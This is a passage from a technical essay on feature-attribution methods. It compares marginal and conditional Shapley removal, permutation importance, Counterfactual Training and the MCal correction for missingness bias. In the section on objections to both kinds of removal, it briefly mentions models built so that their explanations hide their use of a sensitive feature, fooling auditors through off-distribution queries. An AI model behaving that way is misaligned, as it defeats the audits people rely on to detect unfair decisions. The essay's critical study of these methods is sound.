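- $v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12 f_B(1,0) + \tfrac12 f_B(1,1) = \tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 2.5$
- $v(\{2\}) = \tfrac12 f_B(0,1) + \tfrac12 f_B(1,1) = \tfrac12 \cdot (-3) + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = -1$
- $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - (-1)) = 2$
- $\phi_2 = \tfrac12(-1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 2.5) = -1.5$

Under conditional removal, fixing either feature at 1 leaves only the file $(1,1)$. So $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ in both models, and each feature gets $\tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$.

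| Model | Marginal $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ | Conditional $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(0.5,\ 0)$ | $(0.25,\ 0.25)$ |
| B | $(2,\ -1.5)$ | $(0.25,\ 0.25)$ |

*Shapley values for the input $(1,1)$.*

Marginal removal gives the models different attributions, but only because it uses their outputs for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Conditional removal doesn't use those outputs, so it gives the models the same attributions and credits a feature that A doesn't use.

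Whether the values for B are informative depends on what could happen to the data. If a clerk mistypes the second entry as 0, B's output jumps from 1 to 4 while A's stays at 1, and the marginal values show that risk in advance. On real files, though, B's output is always 0 or 1, so credits of 2 and $-1.5$ look absurd. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland made this criticism of marginal removal in risk management, where it can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

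Trained models that perform equally well usually differ on some real inputs too. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers of brain data that had similar accuracy but different importance rankings, and their predictions for individual people also differed.

### The causal argument

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through model A on the same data and conclude that marginal removal is conceptually right. Lundberg and Lee, when they introduced SHAP, had instead justified it as an approximation to conditional removal that takes less computation.

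Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. When we observe that $x_2 = 1$, we learn something about $x_1$, so our expectation of the output changes even if $x_2$ has no effect on it. To measure the effect of $x_2$ itself, we have to set it to 1 and leave everything else as it was. In the notation of causal inference, setting the features in $S$ is written $do(X_S = x_S)$, and

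$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is $v_{\text{marg}}(S)$, which is why many papers call marginal removal "interventional".

Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of a person from the numbers that someone enters into the model. A higher salary may well lead to higher savings, but typing a higher number into the salary field doesn't change the savings field. The entered numbers cause the output, however the true features affect each other, so the argument avoids the objection that setting one feature would change others. This makes it widely applicable, but it also limits the conclusion, because marginal values describe the effect of editing a form, which can be very different from the effect of a pay rise.

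The argument also explains why conditional removal gives $x_2$ a credit of 0.25 in a model that ignores it, even though the Shapley axioms guarantee zero credit for a player who never contributes. Janzing and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the value function $v$, not the model $f$. In the conditional game, $x_2$ does contribute, because knowing it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Users, however, care about whether a feature that $f$ ignores gets zero credit.

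Their experiments add less support than their argument does. They computed Shapley values for linear models on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human activity. They compared these values with $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which they took to be the correct answer for a linear model with weights $\alpha_j$. Marginal removal came much closer to this answer than conditional removal did. However, the expression is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so marginal removal could miss it only through sampling error, and someone who prefers conditional values would not accept it as the correct answer.

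Marginal removal breaks the link between known and missing features but keeps the links among the missing ones, because it copies them together from one record. Another variant draws each missing feature separately, which breaks those links too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes impossible inputs even more common, although the analysts in its study rated the resulting explanations the clearest of the variants they saw. Their ratings aren't evidence that the explanations are accurate. It may simply be easier to understand what a model does when someone changes a number than to understand an average over a complicated distribution.

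Researchers still disagree about which definition is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal view as dominant in recent work and in the most common software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) likewise reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular tool for tree-based models, use marginal removal by default. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), published in the same month as the first paper, calls conditional values standard. The package presented in *shapr* (2025) computes conditional values, but it doesn't supply confidence intervals with established guarantees.

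### Credit for features the model never uses

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the complaint about $x_2$ into an axiom, which they call Dummy: if changing a feature never changes the model's output, the feature must get zero credit. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional removal also gave credit to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that, in a fairness review, an explanation could suggest that a model uses a certain feature even though the company had made sure it doesn't.

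Conditional credit can even have the wrong sign. In another of their examples, the model is $f = 100x + y$ and the data consist of three equally common records, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but the conditional credit for $y$ is about $+16.1$ at $(1,0)$ and about $-7.9$ at $(1,1)$. In these data $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so learning that $y = 0$ raises the expected output. A reader who took these credits to describe the function would wrongly conclude that a higher $y$ lowers the output.

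Sparse data cause a further problem. Suppose we estimate conditional averages by looking up matching records, and every value in the file is unique, as with exact incomes and weights. Once we know any one feature, the only match is the file itself. The first feature in an ordering therefore gets all the credit, so averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same amount, no matter what the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting near matches as matches, but each feature's credit then depended on how close a match had to be.

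One of the methods that Frye and colleagues proposed is to train a network to predict the model's output from partial records, but this doesn't automatically solve the problem. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that the network with the lowest possible error on a finite training set reproduces the lookup. Limits on the network's flexibility can prevent this in practice, but then the values depend partly on those limits.

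Sundararajan and Najmi's own proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces each missing feature with its value in one chosen reference input. For a refused applicant, they suggest a reference with the same age and other unchangeable features, so that all the credit goes to things she could change. The method satisfies Dummy, but it still mixes parts of two inputs. To explain $(1,1)$ with $(0,0)$ as the reference, it must run the model on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

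### Forced extrapolation

Running a model on impossible inputs would do little harm if the model had learned something sensible about them. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows how badly this assumption can fail for permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when one column of the data is shuffled. Shuffling is a form of marginal removal applied to a whole dataset. The paper points out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

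Hooker and Mentch generated data with ten features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had weight 1, so they should have come out equally important. When the features were independent, random forests, small neural networks and linear regression all ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, linear regression kept the correct ranking, but the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with weight 1, and often above a feature with weight 1.2.

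To see why, they trained forests on a simpler problem in which the outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but strongly correlated with $x_1$. The data then lie along the diagonal of a square. A forest consists of decision trees, and each tree predicts the average outcome of the training points in the same rectangular cell. In the empty corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, a cell must extend far to include any data. Some cells extend to points where both features are high, and others to points where both are low. The forest's output in that corner therefore changes with $x_2$ as well as $x_1$, and shuffling moves many points there. Neural networks trained in the same way instead gave widely varying outputs away from the data, which can also make a feature look important.

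A defender of marginal removal could reply that Hooker and Mentch judged the rankings by the formula that generated the data, not by what the trained forest computes. The forest's output does depend on $x_2$ in the empty corner, so a score above zero correctly describes the forest. I think this reply succeeds, but it means that the score partly reflects how trees extrapolate to regions without data, which hardly anyone has in mind when they ask which features matter.

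The size of the effect depends on the model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated a version of the test and found that shuffling again inflated the importance of the correlated features for a random forest. For a neural network, however, the importance scores stayed close to those for independent features.

Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing shuffled values that fit the other features, or retraining the model without the feature. On bicycle-rental data, shuffling ranked temperature as important, while retraining on the shuffled column made it look quite unimportant. But retraining measures whether a new model needs the feature rather than whether the original model uses it. If two features carry the same information, a new model can do without either. The retrained score for each of the lender's two identical entries would therefore be zero, which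 is correct about the data but doesn't help determine whether the lender has model A or model B. For correlated features, Hooker and Mentch consider removing pairs together and retraining the most reliable approach.

### Objections to both kinds of removal

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal removal a catch-22. Conditional removal requires a model of how the features depend on each other, in principle for each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features. It also makes the result depend on which columns the analyst includes, even columns the model ignores.

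This can matter a lot in a fairness audit. Suppose a model returns 1 only for men with a steady job, and half of the applicants are men and half have a steady job, independently. The average output is 0.25. Knowing that an applicant is a man, or that he has a steady job, raises the expected output to 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1. For a man with a steady job, sex and the job therefore each get an attribution of $\tfrac12(0.5 - 0.25) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0.375$.

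Now the auditor adds a column for the form of address, which is "Mr" for every man and for nobody else. This column carries the same information as sex, but the model doesn't use it. In a third of the orderings, sex comes first and adds 0.25. In a sixth, it comes after the job but before the form of address and adds 0.5. In the remaining half, it comes after the form of address and adds nothing. The credit for sex drops to $\tfrac13 \cdot 0.25 + \tfrac16 \cdot 0.5 \approx 0.167$, although the model and its decisions haven't changed. Even if we add the 0.167 for the form of address, the total is 0.333, which is less than before.

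Marginal removal would leave the credit for sex at 0.375 and give the extra column zero. But Kumar and colleagues object that marginal removal makes explanations sensitive to things unrelated to what the model learned from its data. They cite researchers who built models whose explanations hide their use of a sensitive feature. This is possible because the explainer queries the model on off-distribution inputs.

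Some of their criticism applies even when the features are independent and the two kinds of removal agree. If a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same credit, whatever its value. With the values 1, 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature gets 3.33. A positive credit also doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. For $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$ and a standard normal $x$, a person with $x = 1$ has the highest possible output, 2, and $x$ gets a credit of $+2$, but increasing $x$ would lower the output. So settling the argument about removal wouldn't be enough to make Shapley values a good guide to action.

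### The function or its use

The disagreement is about whether the question concerns the function or its use. If it concerns the function, every possible input counts, and $f_B(1,0) = 4$ is as much a fact about B as $f_B(1,1) = 1$. Only the inputs that the function will receive matter to its use, and A and B give the same outputs on all of them. Both questions have correct answers, so no experiment can show which is the right one to ask.

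Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the application. They call marginal values true to the model and conditional values true to the data, and think most applications call for marginal values.

**Debugging.** An engineer who wants to know what the code computes needs marginal removal, which Sarpong and Commey also recommend for this purpose. Suppose a plant has two thermometers that always agree. Whether the control model relies on one of them or on the difference between them doesn't matter until one breaks. The readings can then disagree, so $(1,0)$ becomes a real input. The engineer should still check which outputs produced a large attribution, since the attribution may describe an input that no failure could cause.

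**Advice to a refused applicant.** Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending platform, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable because, in a model that is linear in the log-odds, setting feature $i$ to its average lowers the log-odds of default by exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average, which is the feature's marginal Shapley value. The experiment also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others. That is realistic for correcting an error on a form, but it may not be for paying off debts.

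In an audit, the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on what the auditor has to establish. Marginal removal is suited to testing whether the model uses a prohibited field, provided that nobody has designed the model to mislead the audit. It can't show whether decisions follow a protected feature through other columns, but conditional removal can detect this. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index wasn't an input, but it still received conditional credit because it correlates with the inputs. They see this as a way to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, although they admit that one could also just examine the correlations. Such credit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove misuse, because there may be a legitimate reason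 for a model to use a column that correlates with sex.

A biologist who trains a model on gene measurements usually wants to learn about the biology, so another model with the same accuracy would do as well. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values because they also assigned importance to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped.

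Changing the model can also provide much of this benefit. An Elastic Net spreads its weights over correlated features, and its marginal values recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso's did. Fitting it took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. Neither approach shows that a gene causes the response, because in real data a gene may rank high only because it is active together with one that does.

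### Value functions in between

Several researchers have looked for a value function that combines the advantages of both kinds of removal, but the example with two equal features shows that no value function can combine all of them. Model A and a model that returns $x_2$ agree on every real file, so if attributions depend only on the outputs for real files, the two models must get the same attributions. If unused features must also get zero, then $x_2$ gets zero because A ignores it, and $x_1$ gets zero because the other model ignores it. But the attributions must add up to 0.5, so no value function can meet all three requirements.

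Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density of the changed input, so that outputs for improbable inputs count for little:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $x'$ is a reference input. They argue that marginal and conditional values are both too sensitive to the model's behaviour where data are scarce, and prove that theirs is the only value function that satisfies a new set of axioms. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that it explains the product $f \cdot p$ instead of $f$. In their example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal features and $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ completely, so $x_1$ gets zero credit although it is the only feature that $f$ uses.

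Taufiq and colleagues instead proceed as in marginal removal, but discard every changed input that falls outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of natural inputs and average over the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr].$$

In practice, a separate classifier can decide which inputs belong to $\mathcal{Z}$. If we apply the method to models A and B with only the real files in $\mathcal{Z}$, $(1,1)$ is the only changed input left once we know either feature. Each feature gets 0.25 in both models, as under conditional removal, so the method can't distinguish between features that are always equal.

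The method of Taufiq and colleagues can help when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose the two entries differ in 1% of files, half of them $(1,0)$ and half $(0,1)$. For model A at $(1,1)$, conditional removal still gives the unused $x_2$ a credit of $\tfrac12(0.99 - 0.5) = 0.245$. If $\mathcal{Z}$ includes the rare files, the method gives $x_2$ zero credit, as marginal removal does. If the classifier rejects them as unnatural, $x_2$ gets 0.25 again. The result depends on where one draws the boundary around rare inputs, and drawing that boundary is also the hardest part of generating natural inputs.

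Another proposal, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), uses knowledge of which features affect which others to report a feature's direct effect on the prediction separately from its effect through other features. This would help if we knew, for example, that the lender's software copies the first entry into the second. The method would still need impossible files, because setting the second entry by hand can produce $(0,1)$.

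*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates the model's contribution from that of the dependencies between features. The simplest way to get some of this benefit is to report marginal and conditional values side by side. For model A, $x_2$ would get 0 and 0.25, which indicates that its credit comes from the correlation alone. For model B, it would get $-1.5$ and 0.25, and the opposite signs would give a user good reason to check which files produced them.

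## The case for making missing features familiar to the model

Marginal and conditional removal take the model as given and differ only in the inputs they run it on. A developer who can still change the model can instead keep using crude edits, such as black squares and placeholder words, and train the model on examples that contain them. If the lender had trained its model on files with some entries marked "unknown", the output for such a file would depend on the usual outcomes for past applicants with similar files. Unlike infilling, this doesn't require inventing a value for the missing entry. A variant that takes less work leaves the model unchanged and corrects its outputs whenever part of the input is missing.

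### A prediction that no data determined

Sara Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a model does worse on a changed input, one can't tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliarity of the input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this argument incomplete in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They point out that for one trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the prediction, and that asking what the model would have predicted if such inputs had been common in training means asking about a different model.

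According to Hase and colleagues, someone who reads that a word was important expects to find out how the model learned to treat that word as evidence. But when the changed inputs are off-distribution, factors such as the random seed and the model prior also shape the explanation. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and the prior is the set of tendencies that the designers' choices give a model before it has seen any data. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

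Their example is a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative, built by further training BERT, a pretrained language model, on a sentiment dictionary. Explaining a label involves replacing the word with the mask token. Since every input is one word long, the result is always the same: a lone mask token. This token appeared in BERT's original training, but never with a sentiment label, so no data determined what the classifier outputs for it.

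Suppose two classifiers, trained with different seeds, both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. For the mask token alone, one gives 0.2 and the other 0.9. The importance of "wonderful" is then 0.75 in the first classifier and 0.05 in the second, even if the two agree on every word in the dictionary.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the seed also affects predictions for ordinary inputs. If two runs learned to treat "sick" differently, their explanations should differ too. But the data limit how much the runs can differ on ordinary words, whereas nothing limits how much they can differ on the lone mask token. The premise about what people expect is the weaker part of the argument, since Hase and colleagues only suggest it and don't base it on a survey.

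### Counterfactual Training

Their remedy, which they call Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of every text to the training batch. Each copy has the same label as the original but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. The model is therefore trained on as many reduced texts as complete ones.

Making missing features familiar to the model lowered accuracy only slightly, by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six text datasets. The results ranged from a gain of 0.06 points on FEVER, where the task is to check claims against documents, to a loss of 1.46 points on Evidence Inference, which consists of questions about medical trials. In five of the six datasets, the difference was smaller than the margin of error on either accuracy. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs.

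To find out how strange reduced texts are to a model, Hase and colleagues hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the accuracy. They compared five ways of hiding a word:

- replacing it with the mask token
- blocking attention to it, so that the rest of the network can't draw on it
- deleting it and closing up the text
- setting the numbers that represent it inside the network to zero
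- having a language model propose replacements, and averaging the predictions

All five methods remove the same share of words, so Hase and colleagues attribute any difference in accuracy to how the words are removed. In ordinary models, the mask token and blocked attention did best. On film reviews, using zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. They then applied Counterfactual Training to BERT on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method hardly mattered any more.

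Replacements from a language model were often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because they produce the most natural text. But this is weak evidence against natural replacements, partly because the comparison was uneven. For the other methods, Hase and colleagues hid ten different random selections of words and took a majority vote over the predictions, which draws on much more of the text than a single selection. For the language model, they used only one selection to save computation. Fluent replacements can also change the meaning. If the language model completes "The film was ..." with "great" where the reviewer wrote "awful", a classifier that answers "positive" is right about the new text but is marked wrong.

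### Searching for the words that matter

Hase and colleagues also asked which methods find the best explanations, for ordinary models and for models with Counterfactual Training. An explanation here is a set of words $e$, and two scores measure its quality. If $\hat{y}$ is the label that the model gives to the whole text $x$, then

$$\text{Suff} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{\text{only } e})_{\hat{y}}, \qquad \text{Comp} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{\text{without } e})_{\hat{y}}.$$

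Sufficiency is the confidence lost when only the chosen words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when those words are removed, so higher is better. Fong and Vedaldi's preservation and deletion games have the same two aims. Both scores require running the model on texts with words missing, so artifacts can distort the evaluation of an explanation as well as the explanation itself.

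The simplest way to search for good explanations is to try about a thousand random sets of words and keep the best. Hase and colleagues found that only their own method, Parallel Local Search, consistently beat this. It runs ten searches, each of which starts from a random set and repeatedly tries swapping a chosen word for an unchosen one. Each search skips sets it has already tested and keeps a change only if the score improves. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the sets it found in ordinary models had a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME.

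The comparison favours the searches because they optimise the score used to judge the methods, and LIME doesn't. LIME also ranks all the words at once, while a search has to start again for each size of set. When Hase and colleagues gave each search a quarter of the budget, LIME did better in 8 of 24 comparisons. Still, with the full budget, LIME lost even to random guessing on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

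Counterfactual Training often made the scores worse. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness that random search achieved fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues take this as support for their argument that sets that push an ordinary model's confidence towards 0 or 1 are easy to find because reduced texts are off-distribution. The mask that made GoogLeNet miss an espresso was a similar case. But Counterfactual Training also teaches a model to predict from whichever few words remain, so losing any particular words should matter less. Either effect would lower the score, and the experiment can't separate them.

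Hase and colleagues also did not compare explanations between models trained with different seeds, so the claim that their remedy makes the seed matter less remains an inference. They write that they cannot guarantee that the remedy removes the influence of the seed or the prior.

The reduced texts used in training also differ from those used for explanations. Training hides words at random, whereas a search selects the most extreme result out of a thousand. Measuring comprehensiveness can leave up to 95% of the words in place, but the reduced copies in training never keep more than half. Hase and colleagues would prefer to train on the reduced texts that explanation methods produce, but that could take up to a thousand times as many runs of the model, and the texts would change as the model learned. When they tried this in a limited way, such as only in the last pass through the data, the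 scores sometimes resembled those of ordinary models.

Making missing features familiar to the model also doesn't determine what a search should look for. De Cao and colleagues describe a model that reads a string of digits and reports whether it contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient set of digits would return a single 8, although the model counts all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the objective, not the search method. Someone who wants to find every digit the model used has to define "used" and then search for digits that fit the definition.

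### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the way features are blanked out. This bias is worse for an explanation than random error because LIME and Shapley values combine the model's outputs for many changed inputs. Random errors partly cancel out when the outputs are combined, but a shift towards one label remains.

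In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when they put black patches over other parts of the scan, leaving the tumour fully visible. A removal method would have scored the covered patches as evidence of a tumour. Predictions skewed towards "healthy" across the dataset, even when Sridhar and colleagues avoided blanking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely.

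Jain and colleagues found that blacked-out pixels bias image classifiers towards unrelated labels, as with the flatworm and the crossword puzzle, and also make it harder for the model to use the pixels that remain visible. LIME's explanations became inconsistent, and the researchers couldn't tell them from random ones.

Their remedy is a type of network that can run on part of its input. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and converts each one into a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The patches then exchange information through attention, which works for any number of them. One can therefore drop some patches and run the network on the rest, which a convolutional network doesn't allow. Nothing fills the gaps, so there are no black squares that could resemble a crossword. According to Jain and colleagues, this avoids the bias and makes model debugging more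 reliable.

Using a vision transformer isn't enough by itself. The tumour classifier was one too, but Sridhar and colleagues had painted its patches black instead of dropping them. Even when patches are dropped, an image missing half of them is unlike the complete images the network is normally trained on, so each model needs to be tested to see whether it works on such images.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

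Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model chooses each label. Let $p_c$ be the share of unaltered inputs that it labels $c$, and $q_c$ the share after random blanking. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The divergence is zero if blanking doesn't change the share of scans that the model gives each label. If a model labels half of the complete scans "healthy" but 74% of the blanked ones, the divergence is $0.74 \log(0.74/0.5) + 0.26 \log(0.26/0.5) \approx 0.12$ with natural logarithms.

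Their method, MCal, leaves the network $f$ unchanged and corrects its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. For $m$ labels, the correction is an affine map

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $z = f(x')$ is the list of $m$ logits for a blanked input, $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $b$ a list of $m$ numbers. That makes $m^2 + m$ numbers to fit, or 20 for the four labels in the brain-scan data. A user needs only the model's logits, so MCal also works for some models that one can reach only through a provider's interface.

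To fit the correction, one blanks random parts of many inputs $x$ and asks the corrected model to give each blanked version $x'$ the label that $f$ gave to the complete input. If that label is $c$, the loss for one pair is the cross-entropy

$$\ell(W, b) = \log \sum_{j} e^{r_j} - r_c, \qquad r = W f(x') + b.$$

The network is frozen, so $f(x')$ is a fixed list of numbers and $r$ depends linearly on $W$ and $b$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, or bowl-shaped, and it stays convex when we subtract the linear term $r_c$ or add up the losses of many pairs. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a minimum worse than the best one. In tests with different amounts of data, every fit finished within five seconds. But the guarantee covers only the search for the best affine correction, which may still be poor.

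The bias varies with how much of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each blanking rate. They used 16 rates for images and 10 for text and tables. They compared MCal with four alternatives on eight medical datasets:

| Dataset | No remedy | Different fill | Retraining | Built-in handling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
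| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

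*Missingness bias (KL divergence, lower is better), from Sridhar and colleagues. "Built-in handling" means blocking attention to missing parts in the vision transformer and the language model, and the native treatment of missing values in XGBoost, the tree-based model used for tables.*

MCal had the lowest bias on seven datasets, and retraining had the lowest on the brain scans. Built-in handling helped much less than the results of Jain and colleagues would suggest. It slightly increased the bias on brain scans and reduced it only a little on the other two image datasets. With XGBoost, it roughly doubled the bias on one tabular dataset and nearly tripled it on another. XGBoost sends missing values down a default branch at each split of a tree. If the training data had no gaps, it couldn't have determined a sensible default, just as the sentiment dictionary couldn't determine an output for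 the lone mask token.

MCal had an advantage over retraining because it used a specialised correction for each blanking rate, while a single retrained model had to handle all the rates. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal with only one correction typically did worse than retraining. When they trained both for longer on the tables, the results were mixed.

Small differences in these results may not mean much. For tables, Sridhar and colleagues describe the unremedied model and the "different fill" identically, with the mean replacing each missing value, yet the bias on the Breast Cancer data is 0.102 for one and 0.144 for the other. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same positive number. This can't change which label comes first, so it shouldn't change the bias. But an anonymous draft of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*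 lists a bias of 0.781 on MedMCQA with temperature scaling and 0.189 without it. Errors like these are unlikely to explain MCal's improvement over the unremedied model, which is at least fifteenfold on every dataset.

A related method, ReCalX, recalibrates the model's confidence on changed inputs. Decker, Tresp and Buettner introduced it in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025). They show that models give unreliable probabilities for such inputs and prove that this makes explanations worse. Sridhar and colleagues distinguish these unreliable probabilities from the problem they address, which is a shift towards particular labels.

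### Labels for evidence that is gone

Counterfactual Training keeps the original label even when the hidden words were the reason for it. If a review reads "The film was awful" and the training copy hides "awful", the model has to learn to answer "negative" to "The film was ...", which looks like training it to guess.

Hase and colleagues reply that the model can detect that words are missing, and that an ideal model would give a calibrated answer based on the rest. The mathematics supports this, because the same fragment occurs with different labels, and the output that minimises cross-entropy is the probability of each label given the visible words, $p(y \mid x_S)$. If 60% of the reviews that leave a given fragment are positive, the best output is 0.6. A real network may fall short by memorising its training fragments, a problem that Yeh and colleagues raised for estimates of conditional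 averages.

The reply also applies to MCal, whose target is the model's own label for the complete input. If the black patches cover the tumour, the target is still "tumor", but over many scans the correction can learn how often similar logits came from scans with that label. However, according to the anonymous draft, the model's wrong predictions on complete inputs may occasionally lower MCal's accuracy.

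### A retrained model is a different model

If training succeeds, the output for a partial input is $p(y \mid x_S)$. Suppose that the lender whose model ignored $x_2$, the duplicate of $x_1$, retrains it with some entries hidden. Suppose also that all applicants with the file $(1,1)$ repaid their loans and all those with $(0,0)$ defaulted. When only $x_2 = 1$ is visible, the best output is now 1, because every such applicant repaid. The best outputs for partial files equal the values under conditional removal, so each entry again gets a credit of 0.25. An auditor who retrained the model to explain it would therefore learn nothing about which entry the original used.

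Hase and colleagues avoid part of this objection by using the retrained model for the task itself. They contrast this with retraining a separate model only to evaluate explanations, since that model may not reflect the one that makes the decisions. They also argue that better explanation scores are not a reason to prefer ordinary models, because those scores come partly from behaviour that nobody intended. This is a reasonable answer for a developer who can retrain before release, and a loss of 0.7 points of accuracy may be acceptable, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model already in use.

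Even the developer gets only a partial answer, because the lender's new model may use $x_1$ whenever it is visible and $x_2$ only when $x_1$ is hidden. Real files are complete, so $x_2$ would never affect a real decision, but it would still get half the credit.

MCal doesn't have this fault when it uses a single correction for all blanking rates. The correction receives only the logits of $f$, so if $f$ ignores $x_2$, the corrected output doesn't depend on $x_2$ either, and $x_2$ gets no credit. The recommended version, which uses different corrections for different blanking rates, lacks this guarantee. Hiding an ignored feature raises the share of hidden features, which can change which correction is applied, and so change the output.

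But a correction that receives only the logits can't restore information that the network lost before computing them. Sridhar and colleagues illustrate MCal with a blanked scan whose output changes from 70% "healthy" to 40%. With two labels, lowering the logit for "healthy" by about 1.25 produces this change. The same correction would apply to every scan with the same logits, including one of a healthy brain that also produced 70% when blanked. Retraining can teach a network to tell two such scans apart, because it changes how the network processes the image.

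### What matching label frequencies can show

A low KL divergence doesn't show that the individual predictions are right. Suppose half of the scans show a tumour, and blanking makes the model mislabel every scan. Each label would still make up half of the predictions, so the divergence would be zero.

An ideal model can also score badly. If 60% of patients have a tumour and the whole scan is blank, the best guess is always "tumour". The share of that label then rises from 0.6 to 1, which gives a divergence of $\log(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$.

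MCal is also almost bound to do well on this measure. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each $b_c$ is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{corrected probability of } c\bigr] = \text{share of complete inputs labelled } c.$$

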